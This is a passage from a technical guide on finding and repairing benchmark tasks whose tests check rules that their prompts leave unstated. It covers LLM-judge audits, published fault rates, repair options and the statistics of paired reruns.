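If a company's developers write detailed requests, the company will learn more from scores on prompts that state the rules. If they usually write one line and expect the agent to work out the rest, the company needs scores on incomplete requests, preferably from a test that lets the agent ask questions.

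## Auditing a prompt against the checks of its scorer

A benchmark's author can look for missing rules without running any model on the benchmark, by comparing each of the scorer's checks with the prompt. Outsiders can do the same if the tests are public. This is slow work for people, so several groups have given it to language models and measured how many known faults the models find.

### One Django task, check by check

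The audit starts from the scorer, because an auditor who starts from the prompt tends to review only the rules that are already there.

1. List every check, including each value the tests compare, each function they call and each input they use.
2. Mark each check as stated, settled or open. For a stated check, quote the words in the prompt. For a settled one, name the convention or the part of the environment that settles it.
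3. For each open check, describe a reasonable correct answer that would fail.

Aggarwal and Hu give almost the same steps to the language models they use as auditors. The second step requires a quotation because someone who knows the expected answer can easily believe that the prompt implies it. Having to copy out the supporting sentence shows when there isn't one.

One of their examples is django-16667, a SWE-bench Verified task. Django's SelectDateWidget is a form control for choosing a year, month and day. If a request contains an extremely large number for one of these, the widget crashes with an OverflowError. The issue is a request to fix this crash. The hidden test passes such a number to the widget's `value_from_datadict` method and requires it to return the string "0-0-0".

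| Check | Status | Reason | Reasonable fix that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large number causes no crash | Stated | The issue asks for this | None |
| The fix works through `value_from_datadict` | Settled | The widget already reads submitted dates this way | None |
| The method returns exactly "0-0-0" | Open | The issue gives no return value | Return the submitted values |

The fix in the last row is sensible because the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A developer who followed the existing code would do the same here, which would stop the crash but fail the test.

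In the third step, a contrived fix doesn't count, and neither does one that handles only the exact number in the bug report. If one reasonable fix fails the check, the check is unstated, even if nine in ten developers would have happened to pass it.

A test can also check a part of the program that the issue doesn't mention. The issue in django-13794 is about the template filter `add`, which fails to join ordinary text to "lazy" text, meaning text that Django computes only when needed. The test also requires the plus sign to work on two lazy numbers outside the filter, so a fix made only inside the filter resolves the issue but fails the test.

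The same procedure works for a quiz's parser and comparison, or for the items in a rubric.

### Two models as judges

Aggarwal and Hu use this procedure to score tasks on a four-point scale they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. The examples below follow those in their instructions to the judges.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the issue describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test clears one and checks that it is empty |
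| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | The issue says 2.5 rounds the wrong way, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | The tests accept only one of several valid results | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires exact wording |
| 4 | The tests depend on how the fix was written | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function instead of saving |

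Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately. Each receives the specification and the tests for the new behaviour, but not the repository or the original fix. The lower score counts, so a task is flagged as overspecified only if both models give it at least 3. Judging a task costs about seven cents.

Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks with known answers. The overspecified tasks were 112 that all three of OpenAI's annotators had marked as likely to reject valid fixes, and 75 from SWE-Bench Pro that another team had repaired for overly narrow tests. The sound tasks were 157 that the annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 public submissions had solved, with noticeably different code. They developed the instructions on 40% of these tasks and ran the final version once on the other 206.

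In that final test, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). These are good results, but the tasks were clear cases. Nobody has measured accuracy on borderline tasks, which could be much lower.

The judges found 97% of the faulty tasks from OpenAI's annotation but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro. Prompts in SWE-Bench Pro are longer and already state many names and messages, so the remaining gaps are harder to notice. Claude alone found the same share of faulty tasks and flagged the same share of sound ones as the two judges together, so adding GPT-6.1 Sol improved neither rate. On its own, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the faulty tasks but also flagged 18% of the sound ones.

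The four false alarms are arguably correct. In each, both judges found a choice that the issue left open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error. Nearly every submission made the choice the test required, so the task counted as sound. By the procedure above, these are still unstated checks, and a future model that chose differently could fail them.

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). At the measured error rate, no more than about 20 of the 117 would be false alarms. The figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain, because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from it that they knew to be sound.

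On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Some of that gap is due to difficulty, since the judges flagged harder tasks more often. But the gap remains among tasks of similar estimated length. Among tasks that OpenAI's annotators thought would take under 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged tasks and 93% of the others. Among those expected to take over an hour, they solved 16% and 68%. Either the tests are rejecting correct work or the judges are picking up some other feature of tasks that agents find hard.

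### Loosening the tests and grading again

A failed patch doesn't show that a test is unfair, because the patch may be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests on Verified, then regraded patches that had failed them. The 2,186 patches came from the top 30 submissions and had failed only the tests for the new behaviour.

The model could loosen only requirements that the specification left open, for example by replacing an exact error message with a check on the type of error. Each loosened test still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the original fix and the patches that had already solved the task. The model produced valid loosened tests for 93 of the 108 flagged tasks that had patches to regrade. It left the tests for the other 15 unchanged because it classified them as matching the specification.

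With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches passed (61%). In one pylint task, the issue is a request for the program to stop storing data in a folder called `.pylint.d` and to follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The original test instead requires the user's cache directory. None of the top 30 submissions had solved the task, but all 30 patches passed the loosened test.

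Weakening any test lets more patches pass, so the experiment needed a control. Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and forced the model to loosen one requirement in each. Of the 417 failed patches for those tasks, 120 (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. In four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

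When Claude Opus 5.5 was free to decline, it left all 79 of these tasks unchanged. Under the same instructions, and without the judges' comments, it loosened 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the patches that had failed then passed. These results agree with the judges' verdicts but aren't fully independent of them, because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges.

If every newly passing patch counted as a solution, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. All but two would change rank, and the third-place entry would move to first.

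Those gains are an upper bound on how much the flagged tests underscored these patches. A patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong about the requirement the model removed. The loosened pylint test, for example, accepts almost any absolute path containing the program's name, so it would pass a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to do. The safeguards ensure that a loosened test still detects the original bug, but not that it is strict enough.

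Subtracting the control's 29% from the 61% wouldn't correct it, because the 29% probably overstates how many wrong patches got through on the flagged tasks. In the control, the model had to loosen something even when every requirement was fair. The upper bound also leaves out any overspecified tests that the judges missed.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Auto Benchmark Audit is a tool that looks for all kinds of faults in benchmarks from many fields. Wang and colleagues ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from the release reports of five recent models and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. One agent collects a benchmark's files, and a second, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reads each task and reports faults in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation.

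The second agent rates each fault by imagining five experienced developers who have only the prompt. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work out what the task requires with deliberate effort, though some would choose an interpretation that the tests reject. It is major if even an expert could not work out the requirements. A hard task with a clear prompt has no fault, and neither does a vague prompt whose expected solution is standard in the field.

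The tool found at least one major fault in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks audited | With a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
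| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Only some of these faults are prompt omissions. Instructions caused 65% of the faults in mathematics and 69% in science. Scorers in these fields usually compare the answer with a stored one, so few other faults are possible. In safety and retrieval, the evaluation caused most of the faults (51% and 57%), often because an unreliable language model did the grading. An instruction fault may also be a contradiction or a misleading phrase rather than a missing rule.

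The overall figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues sampled. They audited at most 200 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, so a benchmark with a million questions counts no more than one with 200. The tool reported a major fault in none of the 114 telecom tasks in τ²-bench, but in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 195 of 200 in ClinBench. Rates that close to 100% suggest that one fault recurs throughout the benchmark, or that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of how the benchmark works.

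People who reviewed samples of the tool's findings fully agreed with 73% of 56 major faults, or 91% counting partial matches. For 30 minor faults, the figures were 63% and 83%. The samples came from 12 widely used benchmarks, so they don't show how reliable the tool is on the other 156 benchmarks.

Those results come from the static mode, in which the auditor reads only the task and its scoring. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task, including their commands and the test results. On eight benchmarks audited both ways, the auditor found major faults in 8.5% more tasks on average in trajectory mode. In static mode, it caught only about half of the major faults it reported in trajectory mode. People fully agreed with 23 of 25 findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified.

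Faults that other people have already decided to fix are a better test of the tool. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed changes that Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 separate faults. The trajectory audit found 14 exactly and 3 in part. In one, the agent has to install Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs control the keyboard, but the tests check for the control connection at a file path that isn't in the prompt. In another, the agent has to find the best model on a leaderboard, and the grader counts only models with results on all 28 of the leaderboard's tasks.

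The audit missed an omission in a task about speeding up a database query. The prompt didn't forbid changing the database, but the grader compares the database file's digital fingerprint with the original's and fails the agent if they differ.

### Why audits of the same tasks disagree

Three audits of SWE-bench Verified have produced very different rates. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) reports the third, a manual study that preceded its automatic auditor.

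| Audit | Question asked | Tasks with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu | Would the tests reject any reasonable fix? | 23% |
| Wang, Xu and He | Does the original code change match the issue? | 13.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, static mode | Could competent developers work out what passes? | 4.2% major, 7.2% minor |

Auto Benchmark Audit looks for more kinds of fault than Aggarwal and Hu do but reports fewer, probably because its threshold is higher. Aggarwal and Hu count a task if even one reasonable fix would fail. Auto Benchmark Audit counts one only if most developers would go wrong, and it ignores gaps that ordinary practice fills. For example, if a task requires an exact error message that most developers would guess, Aggarwal and Hu would count it but Auto Benchmark Audit would not.

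Wang, Xu and He compared each issue with the discussion and code of the pull request that resolved it. They found 68 mismatched tasks, but only one whose main problem was exact text missing from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu's judges gave 78 tasks a score of 3, the level for tests that require one particular message, order or value. The gap is too large to come from a few borderline cases. Wang, Xu and He relied mainly on what people had written about each change, and a developer describing a pull request has little reason to mention the exact wording of a test assertion.

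A published fault rate therefore means little unless readers know which question the auditors asked. The strict question is more useful for repairing a benchmark because it reveals gaps that haven't caused trouble yet, but it will overstate how far current scores are off.

### What happens to scores when flagged tasks are dropped

Dropping the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit flagged in trajectory mode raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading entry's score on Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when Wang and colleagues dropped only the flagged tasks with major faults, and to 90.8% when they dropped all the flagged tasks.

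These gains shouldn't be read as points lost to the faults, because flagged tasks are harder on average, and dropping them raises scores even where the flag is mistaken. Suppose a benchmark has 100 fair tasks, and a model solves 72 of the 80 ordinary ones and 8 of the 20 hard ones, for a score of 80%. If an auditor wrongly flags the 20 hard tasks and drops them, the score rises to 90%.

Wang and colleagues also considered whether the trajectory audit flags tasks merely because the trajectories show that an agent failed. The audit also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, sometimes more of them than the static audit did. This makes it less likely that the audit just repeats the scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of task difficulty. A fairer comparison would be to drop the same number of unflagged tasks of similar difficulty and see how much of the gain remains.

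Changes in rank need the same caution. When Wang, Xu and He dropped their 68 mismatched tasks, 84 of the 131 agents on the public leaderboard changed places, mostly by one or two positions, and pass rates rose by an average of 2.77 points. Dropping 68 tasks at random would also make closely matched agents swap places. Wang, Xu and He say that the link between mismatched tasks and agents' failures is not evidence that the mismatches caused the failures.

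### Auditors that read more than the prompt and tests

In some benchmarks, the missing rule is in the program that produced the reference answer, not in the tests. *BIXBench* is a set of bioinformatics questions, many with numerical answers. The only visible check is that the model's number matches the stored one, but the program that computed the stored number may include choices missing from the question. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in which the model must find the correlation between gene length and average gene activity, but the reference program first leaves out some genes based on their activity. In another case, the model must compare patients with healthy controls, but the program also adjusts for sex.

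Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool that reads the instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment together. Giving the original fix to Aggarwal and Hu's judges made no measurable difference, presumably because the tests already showed what they required. On BIXBench, an auditor who can't see the reference program has almost nothing to compare the question with.

Tu and colleagues tested whether models could find 24 separate faults, drawn from experts' independent revisions of 17 of 50 BIXBench questions. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 13 (54.2%), and the five together identified 20 (83.3%). Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 using Claude Opus 4.6. All five models also flagged a reference program that silently drops two samples, a fault the experts had not marked.

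Pooling five models' reports finds more faults but produces many more reports to check. The five made 383 reports on the 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 that didn't match the experts' revisions and judged 24 to be strong candidates, which described five distinct problems. The review took less than an hour, and the models' work cost under $15. Aggarwal and Hu instead required their two judges to agree. Pooling makes sense when a person will check each report before changing a task. If the number of flags is itself the result, it is better to require agreement.

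On a second benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, the best model found 10 of 12 faults that the benchmark's creators had confirmed. BenchGuard had originally discovered those 12 faults, so this result doesn't show how many it would miss. GPT-5.4's count rose from 7 to 10 when it could also read programs that agents had written. When the scorer rejects such a program even though it is correct, the rejection can reveal a rule that nobody notices by reading.

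The automatic version of PAIChecker reads the issue, the pull request and the discussions around both, then checks its conclusion against the code. In 12 of the 68 mismatched tasks, the person who filed the issue later added missing information in the comments, which the benchmark doesn't show to the agent.

Wang, Xu and He report up to 92.1% accuracy in deciding whether a task is mismatched, but accuracy can be misleadingly high when most tasks are sound. If 13.6% of tasks were mismatched, as on Verified, an auditor that never reported a mismatch would be right 86.4% of the time. Comparing PAIChecker with other automatic methods is more informative, and it beat them by 2 to 12 points, depending on the model and dataset.

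SPICE, a tool from 2025, uses a language model to reproduce the ratings that OpenAI's annotators gave when they built SWE-bench Verified. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its ratings matched the annotators' majority verdict on 87.3% of 110 tasks for whether the issue was clear, but on only 68.5% for the tests. To rate the tests, it also uses the original fix and a map of the repository. This rating doesn't distinguish tests that are too strict from tests that are too weak, so it can't identify prompt omissions on its own.

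A newer tool, ExLabel, has a similar weakness. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) argues that fixed instructions like SPICE's are too general for unusual cases, so ExLabel builds up guidelines from past human verdicts and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. One task asks for Django to phase out a template filter, but the test requires a warning whose exact wording the issue doesn't give. The model approved this test without guidelines, but when given a guideline against imposing details the task doesn't require, it agreed with the human annotators that the test was inadequate. Even so, ExLabel wrongly flagged an average of 15.1% of sound tasks when judging tests, compared with 3.3% when judging descriptions.

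The main reason to tolerate such errors is the audit's low price. According to the same paper, human annotation takes about $100 and an hour of work per task. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about 60 cents per task.

### When a flag is right for the wrong reason

Suppose an auditor flags 45 of 50 tasks that are known to be faulty. If any flag counts as a detection, it has found 90% of the faulty tasks, but an auditor that flagged every task would score 100% on this measure. If only 20 of the 45 reports name the actual fault, someone repairing the benchmark will get useful help on 40% of the 50 tasks.

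*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) introduces Task Verification Bench, which gives an auditor the original files of tasks with faults that benchmark authors acknowledged in later versions. Counting any flag on a faulty task as a success overstated the share of faults found by up to 54 percentage points. When the auditor had to identify the actual fault, GPT-5.4 working through Codex found between 35% and 60% of the faults, depending on the benchmark.

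Aggarwal and Hu's 89% is one of the more generous figures, since it counts every faulty task the judges flagged, even if their explanation was wrong. It should be less inflated than most, because the judges look for only one type of fault and every faulty task in the test had that type. But a task can have several open requirements, and the judges might have named a harmless one. After the model loosened the tests for 93 tasks, at least one previously rejected patch passed on 86 of them. This is some reassurance, because it would be unlikely if the judges had usually pointed to the wrong line.

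### Checks before release

Missing rules are best found before anyone publishes scores that depend on them. The benchmark's author knows where each check came from, but Tu and colleagues blame that familiarity, the "curse of knowledge", for many omissions. The person who compares the checks with the prompt should therefore be someone who hasn't seen the reference solution.

Tasks can have faults even after long review. According to the blog post *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2 before release. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, later audited the benchmark with automated checks and a language model as judge, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some of the faults arose after release, when outside software and websites that the tasks relied on changed. For prompt omission, the most useful review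 question is whether the instructions include every behaviour the tests check. Reviewers can answer it one check at a time, and they are less likely to answer it carelessly than a general question about whether the task is clear.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, covers a wider range of problems. It has sections on task validity (roughly, whether succeeding requires the ability the benchmark is meant to test), outcome validity (whether a pass means the agent did the task) and reporting. A rule missing from the prompt causes the reverse of an undeserved pass, because the agent can do the task and still fail. Experts apply the checklist by hand, which Wang and colleagues see as its main limitation.

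Some benchmark builders now automate part of the review. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) filters software tasks for quality as they are collected and compares the filters' decisions with human verdicts. It also records whether a failure looks like a limitation of the model or a problem with the environment, such as a test that passes only some of the time. *AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model to look for mismatches between the user's request, the available tools, the expected answer and the scoring. These checks are worth repeating after any edit to a prompt or a test, because the edit can create a new gap between them.

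### What reading alone misses

An auditor who sees only the prompt and the tests can't tell whether nearby code settles a detail the prompt leaves open. OpenAI's agents could tell in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges may flag an exact message that every similar function in the project already uses. The judges may also miss a requirement that seems conventional but that the existing code makes impossible to meet.

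The judges also read only the tests for the new behaviour, although an older test could depend on a detail that the prompt doesn't specify. A rule missing from the issue may appear in one company's system prompt but not another's.

Other faults appear only when the task is run. For example, the static audit of Terminal-Bench 2 could find an instruction to download a video but couldn't show that the link would be unreliable. A tolerance for numerical error can look generous when read and still cause a correct program to fail because it adds the same numbers in a different order. Park found models more useful for faults in the text of a task than for faults in the software around it, which still needed human experts.

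Giving the auditor more access doesn't always help. When GPT-5.4 could use the harness to run its own attempt at a task, it tended to treat failures caused by the benchmark as errors in its own code. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake, and Park concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the design of the audit.

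## Repairing a task and measuring it again

Once an audit finds a check for a rule the prompt doesn't state, the benchmark's author can add the rule to the prompt, loosen the check, accept several answers or drop the task. Adding the rule changes the model's input, so it requires new runs. The other three change only the scoring, so the author can apply them to existing outputs.

### Four repairs

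Stating the rule in the prompt requires no change to the tests or the reference solution, and for the sorting task it takes one sentence. This repair suits a rule that the person making the request would want the model to follow. The added text can give away part of the solution, as it did in *Pixels or Code?* because a program wrote the longer prompts from the benchmark's own records of what should change in each file. A task author can reduce this risk by describing the result a user should see and leaving out how to reach it. Stating a rule can also make the task harder, as the lower solve rates in *SWE-Gate* suggest.

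If nobody would care about the difference, it is better to loosen the check. The sorting test could accept amounts in either ascending or descending order, which would keep the prompt as short as a real request. But a test that only checked for all four records would also pass an unsorted list. In the experiment in the previous section, 29% of failed patches passed after a model had to loosen tests that seemed fair.

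Yao and colleagues wrote new tests from the prompt and kept only those that the reference solution passed. A test written from the prompt alone may check for the wrong result, while one written from the reference solution alone may enforce that solution's incidental choices. The same procedure works for a loosened test, provided the task author also checks that a deliberately wrong answer fails.

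The scorer can keep using exact comparison but check each response against a list of accepted answers. The sorting task has four: D, A, B, C; D, A, C, B; B, C, A, D; and C, B, A, D. A wrong answer can pass only if someone puts it on the list, but a correct answer that nobody thought of will still fail. The list also grows quickly, since three tied pairs instead of one would give 16 valid orders. This repair works well for short answers, such as the alternative names of a hacker group, and badly for programs.

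Dropping a task is the last resort. It makes sense when stating the missing rule would reveal the solution and no fair test can replace the old one. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro removed some tasks for this reason. Dropping tasks leaves the others unchanged, but it usually makes the benchmark easier, because flagged tasks tend to be harder. It may also remove the only tasks that covered some skill. Yao and colleagues point out that removing flawed tasks corrects unfair failures but not undeserved passes on the tasks that remain.

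### A paired run with four prompts

If a model scores higher with the repaired prompt than with the original, the gain could come from the added rule or just from the extra text. Two more prompts help separate these explanations. For the sorting task, the four prompts could be as follows.

| Prompt | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Rule withheld | None |
| Rule stated | "Put the largest amount first and, where amounts are equal, the later date first." |
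| Neutral sentence | "The records come from the sales office, which sends a new file every month." |
| False rule | "Put the smallest amount first and, where amounts are equal, the earlier date first." |

The original scorer grades the responses to all four prompts. The difference in score between the first two prompts is the total effect of the repair. The difference between the prompt with the neutral sentence and the one with no added sentence is the effect of extra text. The difference between the prompt that states the rule and the one with the neutral sentence is the best estimate of the rule's own effect.

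The false rule tests whether the model follows the stated order. If it does, its score should fall below the score with the rule withheld, because it will no longer produce the required order by luck. The same outputs should score high when graded against the false rule. If the false rule raises the score under the original grading, the model must be responding to something other than the stated order, such as a reminder to handle ties. The wrong conventions that Tian and colleagues gave their model on the parts-cost task served the same purpose.

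The neutral sentence should be about as long as the rule. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced each of a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral text, repeated to match the reply's word count. Otherwise, any effect could have come from the conversation being shorter. The neutral sentence also shouldn't encourage the model to try harder, since the robot experiments described earlier found that encouragement alone can help.

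A false sorting rule could conflict with the rest of the program, where every other list runs from largest to smallest. *PsyAgent* (2026), a study of models that act out personalities, noted a similar risk when it swapped in mismatched profiles of nearly the same length, which might contradict other parts of the prompt. A low score with the false rule might therefore result from the conflict, so the comparison with the neutral sentence is more reliable.

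*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a closely related design on 2,133 household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it in the fridge, in a text simulation called ALFWorld. The full instructions had one paragraph of guidance for the type of task and one of general guidance. The results below come from the first of three repetitions.

| Instructions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
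| Both paragraphs | 66.2% |
| General guidance only | 49.3% |
| General guidance, with advice for another type of task | 48.5% |
| Neither paragraph | 42.3% |
| Neutral symbols of the same length as both paragraphs | 41.1% |

The neutral symbols did no better than an empty space, and advice for the wrong type of task did no better than leaving that paragraph out, so the benefit came from the content of the guidance. The other two repetitions gave nearly the same figures. Because the guidance was help with the work rather than a rule the scorer enforced, the experiment shows that the design works but doesn't measure prompt omission.

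### What to hold fixed

The model version, harness, time and token limits, and scorer have to be the same for all four prompts. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which tests whether instruction documents called skills help coding agents, starts each pair of runs from two copies of the same container so both agents find identical files. The runs should also happen in the same period. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) reused some older runs as its comparison and acknowledged that the model's host might have changed it in the meantime. Alternating between the prompts avoids this problem.

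That study ran every task five times with each set of skills and compared the average results task by task. It counted a run that hit a limit as an ordinary attempt and excluded only runs that failed because of system errors. A longer prompt might cause more runs to reach the limit, and excluding those runs would hide this drawback.

The experimenter needs to rerun every task, including those that passed. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each task and the added rule makes no difference. If they rerun only the 30% that failed, 70% of those will pass the second time, and the score will appear to rise from 70% to 91%.

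*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar error in a method for deciding when an agent should load a skill. The method skipped the skill on tasks that had gone well without it, and those same successful runs then counted toward its score. A task with a 70% chance of passing will pass three runs in a row 34% of the time, and scoring it as 100% in those cases adds about 10 points on average. Three versions of the method seemed to gain 2 to 3 points on the real data, but they gained 4.5 to 6.5 points on shuffled data in which the skills had no effect. On fresh runs, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

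The experimenter should also record the solve rate and the compliance rate separately. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents complete and incomplete versions of 48 office and computing tasks and records completion, compliance and overall success separately. Deciding beforehand how large a change will count also helps. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) measured how far its scores moved when nothing had changed (0.037 on its scale) and, before computing any results, set 0.10 as the smallest change worth reporting.

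### Forty gains and twelve losses

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks with the rule withheld and again with it stated, and the results are as follows.

| | Passes with the rule stated | Fails with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the rule withheld | 70 | 12 |
| Fails with the rule withheld | 40 | 78 |

The score rises from 82 tasks (41%) to 110 (55%), a gain of 14 points. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gain. It uses only the 52 tasks whose result changed, because the other 148 don't favour either prompt. If the rule had no effect, each of the 52 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With b tasks changing from fail to pass and c from pass to fail, the statistic is

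(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 12)² / 52 ≈ 15.1.

By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 12 would occur about once in 8,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 7 to 21 points, so the rule almost certainly helped, though how much is less clear.

When few results change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does when comparing two models on Yiddish. That probability depends heavily on the number of changes. In one comparison in *SkillSeam* (2026), a study of collections of agent skills, 27 of 32 tasks changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 67 million times. In another, three tasks changed, also all in the same direction, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

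The 12 losses matter because the same net gain with more losses would be much weaker evidence. If 86 tasks had improved and 58 had got worse, the score would also have risen by 14 points, but the statistic would have been only 5.4. The losses also show that we can't assume the omission explains all 40 gains. In *WatchPoint*, about 11.5% of tasks changed result between two identical runs. At that rate, about 23 of 200 tasks would change by chance, or roughly 12 in each direction. Chance could then explain all 12 losses and a similar number of the gains, leaving about 28 gains that came from stating the rule.

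The added rule may instead have caused some of the losses by making the work harder. The experimenter can check by running the original prompt twice, to see how many results change with no change to the prompt, and by looking at which tests the 12 outputs failed. Failures on the functional tests would suggest that the rule made the rest of the task harder.

### When many tasks share one rule

McNemar's test assumes the 200 tasks are independent. But one missing rule often affects many tasks, and a model that follows the rule on one task will probably follow it on the rest. Suppose the benchmark has 20 rules, each used in ten tasks. If all ten results for a rule always changed together, the experiment would contain only 20 independent observations.

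Usually the results are related less closely than that. With m tasks per rule and a correlation ρ between their changes, the effective number of tasks is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 200 tasks, ten per rule and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 200/5.5, or about 36. The statistic also shrinks by a factor of 5.5, from 15.1 to about 2.7, which is below the usual threshold. The estimated gain is still 14 points, but it could plausibly be due to how the model happened to handle a few rules.

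The loss of information can be large. The ALFWorld tasks of Jiang and colleagues take place in 108 floor plans, and their analysis groups the tasks by floor plan. Scores were 23.9 points higher with the full instructions than with none, with a 95% interval of 19.2 to 28.3. If the tasks were independent, the published counts of 603 gains and 93 losses would give an interval of about 21.7 to 26.1, which is about half as wide. For this comparison, the 2,133 tasks therefore give only about as much precision as 500 independent ones would.

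A simple remedy is to calculate the average change for each rule and test those averages. *SWE-Skills-Bench* treats the ten differences for each of its skills in a similar way. It calculates how often an average as large as the observed one would arise if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. If all ten differences have the same sign, the probability is 2 in 1,024. With five differences, it is 2 in 32, or about 6%, so an experiment on five rules cannot pass the 5% threshold with this test.

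Repeated runs of one task are related in the same way. Running 200 tasks five times gives a more precise result for each task, but it isn't equivalent to running 1,000 different tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore resamples related results as a group. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, a researcher who tests the repair on 20 models will probably find at least one "significant" result even if the repair does nothing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for paired and grouped comparisons, and for estimating in advance how many questions are needed to detect a given difference.

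### Reading the results

| Rule stated | Neutral sentence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | No gain | The prompt omitted a rule that the model needed |
| Gain | Similar gain | A general effect of changing the prompt |
| Large gain | Smaller gain | Some of both |
| No gain | No gain | The model can't meet the requirement, or it had already inferred the rule |

Jiang and colleagues report a small example of the second result. On 40 questions about images, a model scored 62.5% with the basic prompt and 65.0% with an added instruction to ground its answers in the image. A generic instruction of equal length also produced 65.0%, and the model answered the same questions correctly with both. Without the generic instruction for comparison, someone might have credited the gain to the grounding instruction. The gain of 2.5 points is only one question, so even the general effect of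 adding an instruction may be chance.

When neither sentence helps, the compliance rate without the rule in the prompt usually shows why. If the rate was already high, the model had probably inferred the rule. If it was low and stayed low, the model couldn't follow the rule or didn't try to.

How to interpret a null result also depends on whether the added text contained the missing rule. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit from files that describe a project to the agent, and concluded that attempts failing only one to four tests did so from a lack of skill. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The study calls this a poor design choice. But if the task description didn't ask for early renewal, the requirement was an unstated check, and a project file that also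 left it out couldn't have helped. Rerunning the task with that one requirement added to the prompt would show whether the agent failed because it lacked skill or because it was never told the rule.

### Why only the missing rule should be added

An author who finds one omission may be tempted to improve the rest of the prompt at the same time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested such improvements on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used three sets of 30 cases: extracting information into JSON, answering questions from supplied passages with citations, and following instructions about format or refusal. Simple programs checked, for example, that the whole response was valid JSON, that it contained a citation marker and an expected term, or that it had the right number of bullet points. A case passed only if the response passed every check.

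The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30, for Llama and then Qwen.

| Prompt | Extraction | Cited answers | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 4 | 19, 26 | 20, 20 |
| Plus a short reminder to follow instructions | 0, 4 | 19, 24 | 20, 20 |
| Plus generic rules after the task | 2, 22 | 22, 9 | 20, 17 |
| Plus a full "improved" system prompt | 28, 30 | 16, 16 | 24, 19 |
| Plus general guidance that preserves each task's own rules | 29, 25 | 16, 21 | 24, 23 |

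The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and lowered its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. An author who looked only at extraction would have thought the prompt was fixed. Even the last version, which Commey designed to avoid conflicts with the tasks, lowered both models' scores on cited answers.

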